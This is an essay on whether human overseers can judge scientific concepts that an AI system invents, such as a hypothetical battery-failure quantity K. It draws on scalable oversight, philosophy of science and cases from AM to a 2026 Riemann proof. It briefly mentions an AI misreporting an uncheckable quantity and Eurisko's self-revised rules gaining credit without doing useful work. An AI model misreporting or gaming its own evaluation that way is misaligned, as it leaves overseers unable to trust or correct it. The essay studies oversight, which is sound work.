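# Can human overseers evaluate scientific concepts that an AI introduces outside existing ontologies?

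## The question and the argument for a negative answer

An AI system that learns from scientific data may describe that data with concepts that no human science contains. The people responsible for the system then have to decide whether to trust its reports, and they may be unable to do so because the reports rest on concepts they lack. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* presents a recent version of this worry, that AI systems may produce scientific knowledge in "concepts that do not map onto our own" and in forms that suit other AI systems better than human readers.

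In a hypothetical case, a battery manufacturer has an AI system that predicts which cells will fail. With each forecast, the system reports a number labeled K. K is not temperature, internal resistance or any other quantity in battery chemistry, and the company's engineers cannot express it in terms of quantities they know. The system then recommends changing the design of a new battery pack, and the only reason in its report is that K is high.

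Battery chemists describe cells in terms of ions, electrolytes, voltages and reactions. These kinds, properties and relations make up their ontology. A model has an ontology too, whether or not anyone can read it. A concept is a reusable unit of description that groups cases and supports predictions about new ones. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a similar approach, on which a concept is a body of information that a thinker uses to categorise things and draw inferences about them. K does this for the system, so K is a concept. It may or may not also be a kind, which is a grouping that somebody claims to exist in nature and not only in the description. Lithium is a kind, but the cells that the company happened to test on a Tuesday are not. An artefact is a pattern that people mistake for a kind but that comes from the instrument, the data or the model. K would be an artefact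 if it turned out to track which of the company's test chambers a cell had been in.

The overseer is whoever must judge the system's output before anyone trusts it or acts on it, such as an engineer, a safety board or a regulator. The overseer's familiar vocabulary is the set of terms they already understand and can check directly, such as "caught fire" or "lost a fifth of its capacity". Validation is the process by which a community comes to accept, on evidence, that a proposed concept picks out something real and useful. Validating K could take battery chemists years, but the overseer has to reach a judgment before the launch date.

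Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, a 2024 paper, poses the general problem of how to evaluate AI systems on tasks that people cannot complete themselves. K adds a further difficulty, because the engineers do not know what it is for K to be high, whereas an overseer who faces a million lines of code at least knows what it would be for the code to work. The related problem of ontology identification runs in the other direction, from the concepts people care about to whatever corresponds to them in a model's ontology. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge made this problem a central concern.

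### Four judgements about K

"Can the overseer evaluate K?" could mean any of these:

- Does K predict failures?
- Is K a real kind or an artefact?
- Is K worth adopting as a term of battery science?
- Is the new design safe by the overseer's own standards?

To test K's predictions, the engineers can collect and seal forecasts based on K for cells that nobody has tested yet, then later count how many were correct. They can do this without knowing what K is, as long as they know what a failed cell is.

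Good predictions would not show that K is a kind. If K tracks which test chamber was used, and one chamber damages cells, K will keep predicting failures as long as the company uses the same chambers, but will stop once the batteries are in customers' cars. The engineers need variation missing from the original data, such as other laboratories, instruments and cell designs, to tell a kind from an artefact.

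Whether a term is worth adopting sounds like a matter of taste, but Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give a formal test for it. Take a family of tasks, which for K might include forecasting failures, choosing electrolytes and setting charging limits. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that someone can find within a fixed search budget using the present vocabulary, and count it as infinite if there is none to find. Let L′(f) be the same length once K has joined the vocabulary, and L(K) the cost of describing K in the old terms. K earns its place if

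L(K) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

where the sums run over the whole family, and if some tasks that had no solution within the budget now have one. (Read literally, a single unsolvable task makes the right-hand side infinite, so the inequality is only informative about tasks that already had a solution.) The term to watch in K's case is L(K). If the only definition anyone can give is the network that computes K, the description is enormous, and K has to help with a great many tasks to repay it.

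The safety judgement uses only familiar vocabulary. Suppose the overseer's standard is fewer than one fire in ten million packs. The overseer could ignore K, build the redesigned packs and watch them for fires. But if n packs run without a fire, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fire rate is about 3/n, so meeting this standard by direct testing would take about thirty million packs. Nobody will test that many before a launch, so a quantity like K is tempting to use, and the overseer cannot always judge by results alone.

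Judging whether K is real is different from judging whether the new design is safe. The design could be safe even if K is an artefact, and even if K is as real as temperature, the change that lowers it could create another hazard that K does not measure.

### A claim in old terms and a new term

Suppose the system had reported instead that the electrolyte breaks down at 50 °C. An engineer without a laboratory could not check this, but would know what evidence would settle it and whom to ask. In *Experts*, an essay on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, Goldman (2001) distinguishes epistemically esoteric statements from semantically esoteric ones. A novice understands the first kind, such as the electrolyte claim, but cannot assess whether they are true. The novice cannot assess the second kind, such as "K is high", because they use vocabulary the novice does not understand.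 K is harder to evaluate than Goldman's cases, in which some people have always mastered the technical vocabulary and the novice can find another expert to consult. As far as anyone at the battery company knows, no person has mastered K.

Carnap (1950), in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, drew a related distinction between internal and external questions. Internal questions are asked within a linguistic framework that people have already accepted, meaning a set of expressions with rules for using and testing them. Whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk is an internal question, and the rules determine what counts as evidence for an answer. Whether to accept the framework itself is an external question, which Carnap considered a practical decision that is neither true nor false. Facts about how efficient, fruitful and simple the new language would be still bear on that decision,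 though these are matters of degree. Quine's attack on the distinction persuaded most later commentators, but Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that it leaves Carnap's central points untouched.

K is a smaller addition than the ones Carnap discussed, which were whole systems such as numbers or space-time points. It is a numerical property of a cell, so it fits into the existing framework of physical magnitudes, and the question whether K rises with age already makes sense. But the engineers lack a rule for measuring K independently. Without one, they can't tell when the system misreports K, because for them K is whatever the system reports.

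Cao and Yang add that some checks are merely slow, while others may lack a standard for success. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but everyone knows what success would look like. With a new basic term, people may be unable to express the tasks that would justify it until they have the term. Cao and Yang's examples include entropy and the gene, which proved useful through later theories and experiments. Counting K's successful forecasts is at worst slow. Deciding whether battery science should adopt K may lack a standard, because somebody has to choose the family of tasks in advance.

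### The argument

The case for thinking that overseers cannot do this runs as follows.

1. Capable AI systems will use concepts outside human ontologies.
2. Nobody can evaluate a concept without possessing it.
3. Overseers cannot acquire such concepts in the time and at the cost available.

Therefore overseers cannot evaluate the concepts that such systems introduce.

The argument is valid. If overseers must possess a concept to evaluate it, and they cannot come to possess these concepts, then they cannot evaluate them. The first premise states that there will be such concepts. Whether the argument is sound depends on what the premises mean and whether they are true on that reading.

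Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They disagree with the view that larger models will converge on human understanding, and expect the gap to widen because superhuman systems will by definition do things that people do not yet know how to do. But superhuman performance does not by itself show that a system uses concepts humans lack. A chess program could beat everyone by searching further ahead through positions that it evaluates in ordinary terms. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that machines work on higher-level concepts as they become smarter, but higher-level concepts can still be human ones.

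There is also an argument from counting. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. The finite descriptions that one can write in any ordinary alphabet form a countable set. If a model has infinitely many possible internal states, there are uncountably many ways to divide them in two, so some divisions have no finite description. A real computer has only finitely many states. N states allow 2^N divisions, and someone could in principle describe each one by listing its members, although most of the lists would be hopelessly long. The argument covers only possible distinctions, nearly all of which are arbitrary divisions that no model uses. Pierucci and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether trained models use any distinctions that humans cannot express.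 They explain that existing research has not answered this question because most methods for looking inside models start from a human label and search for a match, so they mostly find human concepts.

So the premise requires a network to contain strange distinctions that affect what the system does and matter for outputs that an overseer must judge. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states the opposing conjecture, "explanatory optimism". Its strong form holds that everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences is human-understandable, and its weak form holds that most of it is. The paper offers no arguments for the conjecture and leaves its proof or refutation to others.

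How far the concepts lie outside human ontologies also matters. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a data-mining system that investigates why people in some community are dying younger. It finds a crucial factor and points to instances: some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds, a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undetected disease, which investigators would mainly need to name. Or it might cut across categories like "disease" and "violence" so badly that investigators would not know what sort of thing to look for. The undetected disease is easier to believe in, but people learn about new diseases all the time, so it lends little support to the claim that overseers could not learn such concepts.

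Philosophers disagree about what it takes to possess a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an abilities view, on which having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. By that standard, an engineer who sorts cells by their K readings and infers that the high ones will probably fail has a good part of K. Fodor's *Having Concepts* rejects such accounts and proposes that having a concept is being able to think about the things it applies to "as such". The engineer may not be able to do that with K.

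The argument must use "possess" in the same sense in both places where it relies on the word. If sorting and inferring are enough to possess K, overseers might acquire it fairly easily, which would weaken the premise about time and effort. If possession takes more, that premise looks stronger, but a defender of the argument then has to explain why an engineer who doesn't possess K in this sense cannot count how many K forecasts came true.

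Naming a concept is presumably not enough to evaluate it on any account. Cappelen and Dever give the example of the word "gloobish", which people could define as having whatever feature the AI system picks out when its red light flashes. The definition gives them only indirect access to the feature, which they already had by quoting the machine. Hewitt and colleagues likewise say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. But researchers can do much more than name something and still not understand it. Pierucci and colleagues separate designation from interpretation: researchers can locate a structure in a model, measure when it is active, alter it and record the effects, all without being able to say what it represents. For the premise to be true, even this must fall short of evaluation.

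The argument also has to deal with second-hand grounds. Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons can still have reasons to believe that those reasons are good, such as the expert's strong track record or the agreement of other experts. For K, the track record is available. Agreement is harder to get, since the only other "experts" may be AI models that learned from much the same data. The overseer also faces four different judgements, and the conclusion covers them all only if the premise holds for each. For example, the premise could be true of judging whether K is worth adopting but false of judging whether K predicts.

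Goldman stipulates that time, cost or ability will keep novices from becoming experts before they have to decide. Someone would have to show that the same is true of AI overseers, and it could be true in two ways. The concepts might be beyond people altogether. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* reserves the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that are effectively untranslatable into human ones. Alternatively, people might be able to learn the concepts, but not soon enough. Explanatory optimism conflicts with the first possibility but is compatible with the second, because even its strong form assumes that people have sufficient time, good explanations and cognitive tools.

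Hewitt and colleagues borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea of a range between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. A new word has a chance of catching on if its concept falls within that range, which differs from person to person. A regulator has many people, though, and could perhaps get by with a few specialists who have learned K and can answer the others' questions. The premise therefore depends on how many hours a concept takes to learn, how many people must learn it, how fast new concepts arrive and how long the decision can wait. A safety board with two years to assess a single K is in a very different position from a reviewer who must sign off on forty new quantities within a week.

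## When a concept lies outside an existing ontology, and whether AI has produced one

The premise that capable AI systems will use concepts outside human ontologies could be true in several ways, some of them harmless. A concept can be new in at least four:

- A new member of a known kind. A survey telescope picks up an asteroid that nobody had catalogued.
- A new kind in a slot that the ontology already has. Mendeleev's periodic table had a gap below aluminium, and in 1875 the chemist Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium, which fitted it.
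- A new term that people can define in old terms. The Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether a flow will be smooth or turbulent, is density times speed times length, divided by viscosity.
- A new term that nobody can define in old terms. "Mass" and "force", as Newton used them, had no equivalents in Aristotle's physics, and students learn the two together from laws and experiments that involve both.

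*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how advanced AI systems will represent the world, draws a coarser distinction. An ontic shift happens when an agent comes to believe in a particular entity, such as a dog called Fido. An ontological shift happens when the agent starts or stops believing in an entire class of entities, or rethinks their basic structure. The discovery of gallium would count as an ontological shift by that definition, yet it gave chemists little trouble because they already knew how to test whether something was an element. The Reynolds number can be explained in one line, after which anyone who can measure a speed can check a claim about it. An overseer would be as stuck as the premise suggests only if nobody could define the new term in familiar vocabulary.

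The essay's author expects human concepts to hold up for things people perceive, such as dogs, but expects alien concepts in theoretical science. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics but changed their concepts of dogs much less.

### Grue

A term can have a clear definition in familiar words and still be useless for prediction. The standard example is Nelson Goodman's "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is grue if somebody examines it before some future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second statement implies that emeralds miners dig up in 2031 will be blue.

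Goodman argued that logic alone does not favour "green" over "grue", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date and "green" seems not to need one. He introduced a partner term, "bleen", for things that somebody examines before the date and finds blue, and for all other things that are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman concluded that people project "green" into the future because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many predictions that came true.

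That is awkward for machine concepts, which have no such history among people when they first appear. They could also realistically go wrong in a similar way. If the battery company's K only tracks which test chamber a cell was in, it is a little like "grue", and testing more cells from the same chambers would never reveal the problem.

### Terms that resist translation

Thomas Kuhn gave the best-known account of terms that people cannot define in an older vocabulary. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he called the theories on either side of a scientific revolution incommensurable, a mathematical term for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. He later narrowed the claim to small groups of connected terms. Ptolemaic astronomers, for example, counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, while Copernicans counted the Earth but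 not the Sun or Moon. The two groupings overlap, but neither contains the other, so Kuhn held that a Ptolemaic astronomer could not express the Copernican statement that planets travel round the Sun.

Donald Davidson made the main objection to the idea of untranslatable concepts in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He pointed out that Kuhn explained older ways of thinking in modern English, and readers understood him. If someone can say in plain words which bodies Ptolemy counted as planets, then Ptolemy's term can be translated, even if the translation is long. Davidson also doubted that people could have grounds for calling something a language if they could translate none of it.

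Kuhn replied in 1983 that translating a word is different from learning it. Eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. A historian can become bilingual by learning to use the word as they did, and still have no modern equivalent for it.

Davidson seems right that examples of untranslatable terms tend to undermine themselves. But Kuhn's reply that people do learn such terms matters more for overseers. If he is right, an untranslatable concept would support the premise about alien concepts, but not the further premise that overseers can't learn them.

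There is also reason to doubt that a computer's output could ever be strictly undefinable. If the network that computes K takes in voltages, temperatures and times and outputs a number, then the network is itself a definition of K in existing terms, however long. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue that people need new words to understand AI, concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be "long and cumbersome". They object to the length, and give the example of someone who has no word for "house", has to describe one each time, and then tries to come up with "houseboat".

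The network does not determine what K measures. A thermometer's construction determines what number it shows, but "temperature" does not mean that number. People expect other thermometers to agree with it, and they discard the ones that don't. Similarly, if K tracked an unknown condition inside the cell, the network would be one imperfect instrument for measuring that condition, and chemists might need new theory to describe it. So a machine could lead people to an undefinable term even though every number it printed had a definition.

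### When a new term pays for itself

Cao and Yang set two conditions for a new term, or "primitive". The first, amortised compression, is the inequality that K had to satisfy. Defining the term must add less length than using it saves across a family of tasks.

If the primitive takes 40 bits to define and shortens the solution to each task from 30 bits to 20, ten tasks take 40 + 10 × 20 = 240 bits with it and 300 without it. Three tasks take 40 + 3 × 20 = 100 bits with it and 90 without it. The totals are equal at four tasks and the primitive saves bits only beyond that, so a clever abbreviation that helps with just one problem is not yet much of a concept.

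The second condition, feasibility extension, requires some tasks to go from unsolvable to solvable within the search budget. Even a modest saving of ten bits per task can achieve this, because it makes a blind search about a thousand times shorter. There are about a billion strings of 30 bits and about a million of 20 bits, so a search that can try ten million candidates will cover all the 20-bit strings but only about one in a hundred of the 30-bit ones.

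Neither condition rules out "grue". Description length depends on the language one starts with, and "green" is the longer term for someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen". A standard result in algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions, limits this dependence. Changing from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program, so the starting language matters less as the family of tasks grows. But if every task in the family concerns emeralds that people examined before 2030, "grue" shortens descriptions just as much as "green" does. The family therefore has to include tasks from outside the conditions in which the term arose, and someone has to choose them.

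### AM and the pendulum variables

Computer scientists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether programs can create concepts. Douglas Lenat's 1976 doctoral thesis described AM, short for Automated Mathematician, a program that started with about a hundred concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for modifying concepts and judging which ones were interesting. Lenat reported that it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It also came up with the concept of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. This was new to Lenat, although Ramanujan had published on such numbers in 1915.

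In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna questioned how much of this the program had done. They found that Lenat's description of AM did not always match how the program worked, and that some important steps relied on rules so specialised that they might have been written with the result in mind. Lenat himself later attributed much of AM's apparent creativity to the encoding he had chosen, an explanation that Cao and Yang retell. AM stored its concepts as small Lisp programs, and random changes to those programs often happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

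The concepts that Lenat's program AM produced could all be defined in existing terms, and mathematicians already had the interesting ones. His next program, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of those rules came to receive credit without doing anything useful. Cao and Yang conclude that researchers should test for a new concept by removing it and seeing whether performance drops, instead of relying on an observer's impression that something new has emerged.

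*Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, a 2022 study from Columbia University, comes closer to an AI introducing a concept outside existing ontologies. Boyuan Chen and colleagues gave neural networks videos of moving systems without any knowledge of physics. One network learned to predict upcoming frames using only information that passed through a narrow layer. The researchers then estimated how many independent numbers that layer needed, and trained a second network to compress the system's state into about that many variables.

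One of the videos showed a double pendulum, which is one arm hanging from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. The program estimated that 4.7 variables were needed, which the team thought was close enough. Two of the variables it found corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers tried to match the others to velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. They also filmed systems for which nobody has a short list of variables. The program estimated about eight variables for an inflatable dancing figure and about 24 for a fire.

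The uninterpreted variables can be defined in existing terms. Two angles and two velocities completely determine the state of a double pendulum, so any other quantity that depends only on the state must be a function of those four numbers. Nobody has written down the function for these variables, and it may be too messy to be worth the effort.

The variables may not be kinds either. When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. This is expected, because almost any reversible mixture of four good state variables gives four more that carry the same information. A physicist would choose angles and velocities because they obey simple laws and are useful for other pendulums. The video of one pendulum gives no reason to prefer them, much as emeralds from before 2030 give no reason to prefer "green". The fire is a better candidate for a concept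 that is definable only in principle, because a definition in old terms would require a full physical description of burning gas.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* reported no example of a language model turning its training data into a conceptual discovery like August Kekulé's realisation that benzene is a ring. That is a sensible bar, but chemists already had the concepts of carbon atoms and bonds that describe the ring, so Kekulé's discovery counts as definable in old terms under the four grades above. The same is probably true of most discoveries that people ask AI systems to match.

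A few cases from 2025 and 2026 do include a new term or construction. Hewitt and colleagues trained a language model to use a new word for the model's own notion of a good response, and reported that the word helped them see what sort of response the model favours. But the researchers themselves decided to coin the word and placed it next to "good" in the human vocabulary.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes AI agents that work on questions, definitions and proofs together, as mathematicians do. Starting from data and elementary knowledge, the system recovered homology, an algebraic way of counting the holes in a shape, though "within certain limits". This is decent evidence that a system can form a definable concept, but weak evidence that it would form one that people lack, since homology has been part of mathematics for over a century. An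 experiment whose designers know which concept they hope to see is also open to the questions that Ritchie and Hanna asked about AM.

The most impressive result so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It is written for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, counts 175,187 modules and about 17.4 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that four separate machine checks finished without errors. If AI systems had begun to do mathematics in concepts that people could not express, one might expect to see such concepts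 in this proof.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components. The argument's tools include Galois representations, Iwasawa-type bounds and theta lifts, all established parts of number theory. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a function on another. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the decisive idea was to build a chain of such lifts that grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes under study. Alpöge credits that idea to Claude. The construction is new and striking, and a number theorist can state it in a sentence.

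Lean accepts a new term only if the file builds it from earlier terms by fixed rules or openly adds it as an axiom, and this proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. So with enough patience, someone could trace any term in the archive back to notions that mathematicians already use. This makes formal mathematics a poor place to look for undefinable concepts, however capable the AI system is.

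For now, people lack an explanation. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide, with the help of three AI systems, that described the objects of the construction in the style of classical number theory. The guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it stated in classical terms but did not prove outright. Within two days, then, people had much of the proof's vocabulary in readable form but were still far from following the argument.

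Other recent results rank below this one on the scale or about level with it. An enzyme system resembling CRISPR that Claude agents found in DNA databases is a new kind of system within a category biology already had, and the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 mostly answer questions that people had asked. Anthropic described an earlier result by Claude on the zeta function as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, were new to grandmasters, who nevertheless learned them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that a general concept lies behind the surprising 37th move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, but nobody has isolated one to place on the scale.

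Researchers may also be missing new concepts because they don't test for them. The First Proof project gives AI systems problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes finding the right definitions and frameworks as at least as important as proving conjectures, but says the project has no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. Because the experiment tests proofs, it would be expected to turn up a few striking proofs and hardly any striking definitions, whether or not the systems were good at definitions.

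### Whether language models could do it

The sociologist of science Harry Collins thinks the lack of cases has a deeper reason. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that computers can make discoveries, including ones beyond people, in closed spaces where the rules are fixed or someone has already cleaned the data. His examples are chess, protein folding and mathematical problems. Frontier science also involves deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws in the 1980s, found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. The hard part for Kepler had been getting from raw observations to such data.

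In Collins's view, human intelligence lies in groups more than in brains. No individual controls how English changes, and he thinks the same is true of the specialist languages of science. When scientists run into an unforeseen problem, their community invents the words for it, and a system that isn't a member of the community can't take part.

The evidence comes from *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026). Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competent-looking paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style was wrong. Most of these judgments were tacit, and the physicists had learned to make them by talking to each other.

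In a second example, people who built an early type of laser from the circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, the obvious place for it, and the laser did not work. Groups in contact with a team that had a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept one lead short. The field only later described the difference in terms of inductance. The useful practice existed in workshops and conversation before it appeared in writing. Collins and Thorne argue that because language models learn from writing, a new idea will be almost absent from their data when it matters, and they attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down more of the answers.

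This last claim fits badly with the Riemann proof, because no text contained the answer and the key step came from the model. Collins and Thorne also write that language models are at PhD level in searching the literature but not in original thought, which is hard to maintain after November 2026. Collins could still reply that mathematics is a closed space. His point about BACON also applies to the pendulum study, in which people chose the systems and pointed the cameras. The proof does not refute his narrower claim about new scientific language.

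But even if the narrower claim is right, it does not refute the premise. Collins asks whether a machine can add a word to the language of a scientific community. An overseer has a problem as soon as a machine uses a concept that the community lacks, whether or not anyone adopts a word for it. The Columbia networks belonged to no community and read no text, yet they produced variables that their makers could not interpret. A language model that learns only from text might be less likely to do this than a network that learns directly from instruments.

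Reports of AI agents coining words among themselves offer little evidence. Tony Thorne (2026), in *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, discusses a report on autonomous agents that invent shorthand, learn it from each other and pass it on to other groups, but his list of the findings comes from ChatGPT, which he had asked for its reaction to the report. Even if the report is accurate, shorthand for things that already have names would not introduce new concepts.

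*LLMs can't jump* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reaches a conclusion similar to Collins's by a different argument. It argues that language models have mastered deduction and induction but are "structurally incapable" of abduction, the leap to a cause that would explain a surprising fact. According to the paper, Einstein made this leap by imagining physical situations and the accompanying sensations. The Riemann proof is not a counterexample, because it introduced no new axioms about the world. But "structurally incapable" is a strong claim, and how Einstein made the leap does not show that there is no other way to make it.

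Cao and Yang call the difficulty of inventing and keeping new primitives the "vocabulary gap." They accept that models have concepts, but think models inherit them from training data. As a test, they imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen mathematics, and ask whether it would come up with the concept "number" and keep it for later use. They write that no current system does this, though they report no experiment.

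They also rank systems by how much of their own framework they can change. Systems at the bottom give answers within a fixed vocabulary, with or without a loop that checks and improves those answers. Systems such as DreamCoder are one step up. DreamCoder solves programming tasks, turns recurring fragments into reusable functions and uses the larger library on later tasks. People still supply the tasks and the scoring. A system at the top, where they place no existing system, would invent primitives, keep them and revise the standards by which it judges them.

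The Riemann proof probably belongs near DreamCoder on this scale. Maier reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive, a large stock of reusable parts, while people chose the conjecture and Lean checked the proof. We could tell which new definitions meet the condition of amortised compression by counting how often later modules use each one and measuring how much longer the proof would be without it.

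Cao and Yang mention a theorem that seems to set a harder limit. Avestimehr and colleagues proved that a system cannot discover anything outside the range of things it can generate if retraining never widens that range. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text, including definitions that nobody has thought of yet. The limit therefore depends less on what such a model could write than on how likely it is to write a good new definition, and whether anything would recognise it.

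*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026) stated that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, outside narrow searches through a predetermined space, and that a sceptic could treat every joint discovery as the work of people using a tool. That position has become much harder to hold, although Alpöge did steer Claude to the problem. Who gets the credit makes little difference to an overseer, because a concept that a person and a machine found together can be just as hard to check as one the machine found alone.

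On this evidence, no AI system has yet produced a scientific concept that people could not define in old terms. There is also a general reason why no number that a program computes from familiar measurements will be such a concept. The premise is more plausible if "outside human ontologies" means that the only available definition is too long for anyone to read. The pendulum variables already met that description in 2022. An overseer with two weeks to make a decision gains little from knowing that a definition exists if it consists of a hundred million network weights.

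## How science decided that a new kind was real

Scientists have accepted many new kinds before anyone could define them well. They relied on evidence that something existed and that it differed from everything they already knew. How hard that evidence was to get depended on how much of the ontology was already in place. Physicists who made new chemical elements had the periodic table, which has a numbered place for each one. The discoverer of quasicrystals had a specimen that contradicted the definition of a crystal. Psychologists who study anxiety or intelligence have nothing like the periodic table, and no instrument measures either one directly.

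### New elements

Elements differ in atomic number (Z), the number of protons in the nucleus. Chemists have used it to tell elements apart since Henry Moseley's X-ray measurements of 1913, so they knew what element 105 would be long before anyone made it, but they did not always know whether someone had made it. Laboratories in Berkeley, Dubna and later Darmstadt published contradictory claims to elements 101 to 109 between 1955 and 1984, according to Chemistry World's *Why the rules are changing in the search for superheavies*. The international unions for chemistry and physics, IUPAC and IUPAP, set up the Transfermium Working Group (fermium is element 100) to decide what counted as proof. None of its nine members came from the United States, the Soviet Union or West Germany, where the rival laboratories were.

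*Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical* (Wapstra, 1991) defines discovery as an experimental demonstration, "beyond reasonable doubt", that a nucleus exists with an atomic number nobody has identified before, and that it lasts for at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A nucleus takes roughly that long to acquire its outer electrons, and the group doubted that a nucleus without them, and so without chemistry, should count as an element. Part of the definition is therefore a choice based on what matters to chemists. Claimants don't need to know the exact atomic number if they can show that it differs from all those already observed. The group admitted that "reasonable doubt" was vague, since experts had sometimes had no doubts about reports that turned out to be wrong.

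Claimants to a new element need two sorts of evidence. Characterisation properties, such as a nucleus's half-life or the energy of its alpha particles, let people recognise a sample again. Assignment properties show that the sample is a new element and not an unusual form of a known one. Half-lives seldom help with assignment because theory does not predict them accurately enough. A very energetic alpha particle from a fairly long-lived nucleus strongly suggests an element with an atomic number above 100, but some excited nuclei around element 84 have the same combination.

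X-rays can identify the element, because their energies depend on its atomic number in a known way. A decay chain can also identify it. An alpha particle carries off two protons, so if an unknown nucleus emits one and leaves behind a known isotope of element 105, the unknown nucleus was element 107. The experimenters have to link the unknown nucleus's decay to the later decay of the known isotope, for example by showing that both happened at the same spot in the detector and in quick succession.

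The battery company's engineers could collect characterisation properties of K, such as how it changes with age and temperature, but they have no equivalent of the X-rays.

Wapstra explains that the group would have liked to require confirmation in every case, preferably by another laboratory using a different technique. Repeating the same procedure on the same material has some value, but may well repeat the same unsuspected error. The group did not make confirmation a strict rule because detecting even one atom can take immense labour. It would waive confirmation only if the data left no reasonable doubt and repeating the experiment would be an unreasonable burden.

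The group tested its draft criteria on past discoveries that nobody was disputing, including quite a few cases in which physicists had at first misidentified a nucleus. This was sensible because criteria that would have accepted a known mistake need revision, and that's easier to admit when no laboratory's reputation depends on the answer.

IUPAC and IUPAP had asked for criteria that "must be satisfied", but the group concluded that no such list could cover every case. Hardly any property except an unambiguous X-ray spectrum is enough on its own. Otherwise, recognition depends on combinations of properties that vary between experiments, and the group thought that fixing these in advance would put research in a "strait jacket". History supports the group's view. According to *The search for superheavy elements* (2017), chemists in the early twentieth century recognised a new element by its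 optical spectrum and atomic weight. Several superheavy elements have neither a definite atomic weight nor such a spectrum, so a 1920 rule requiring both would have excluded them. The group left the decision to informed "neutral" physicists and chemists, who would study the evidence and consult specialists. Where several laboratories had contributed, it proposed dividing the credit using a "discovery profile".

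A new group revised the criteria after elements 110 to 118 had filled the seventh row of the periodic table. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues published a draft for comment in 2018, *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Provisional Report)*, and the final version in 2020, *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)*. They kept the 1991 criteria but changed how much weight each one carries and when it applies. Laboratories were now making only a handful of atoms of a new element, sometimes one, where they had once made hundreds. Decay chains had also become harder to use. Hofmann (2019) explains in *Criteria for New Element Discovery* that the chains from elements 107 to 113 led down to known isotopes, and a single chain could be enough. The chains from elements 114 to 118 ended among nuclei that nobody had seen before, so physicists had to combine results from several experiments.

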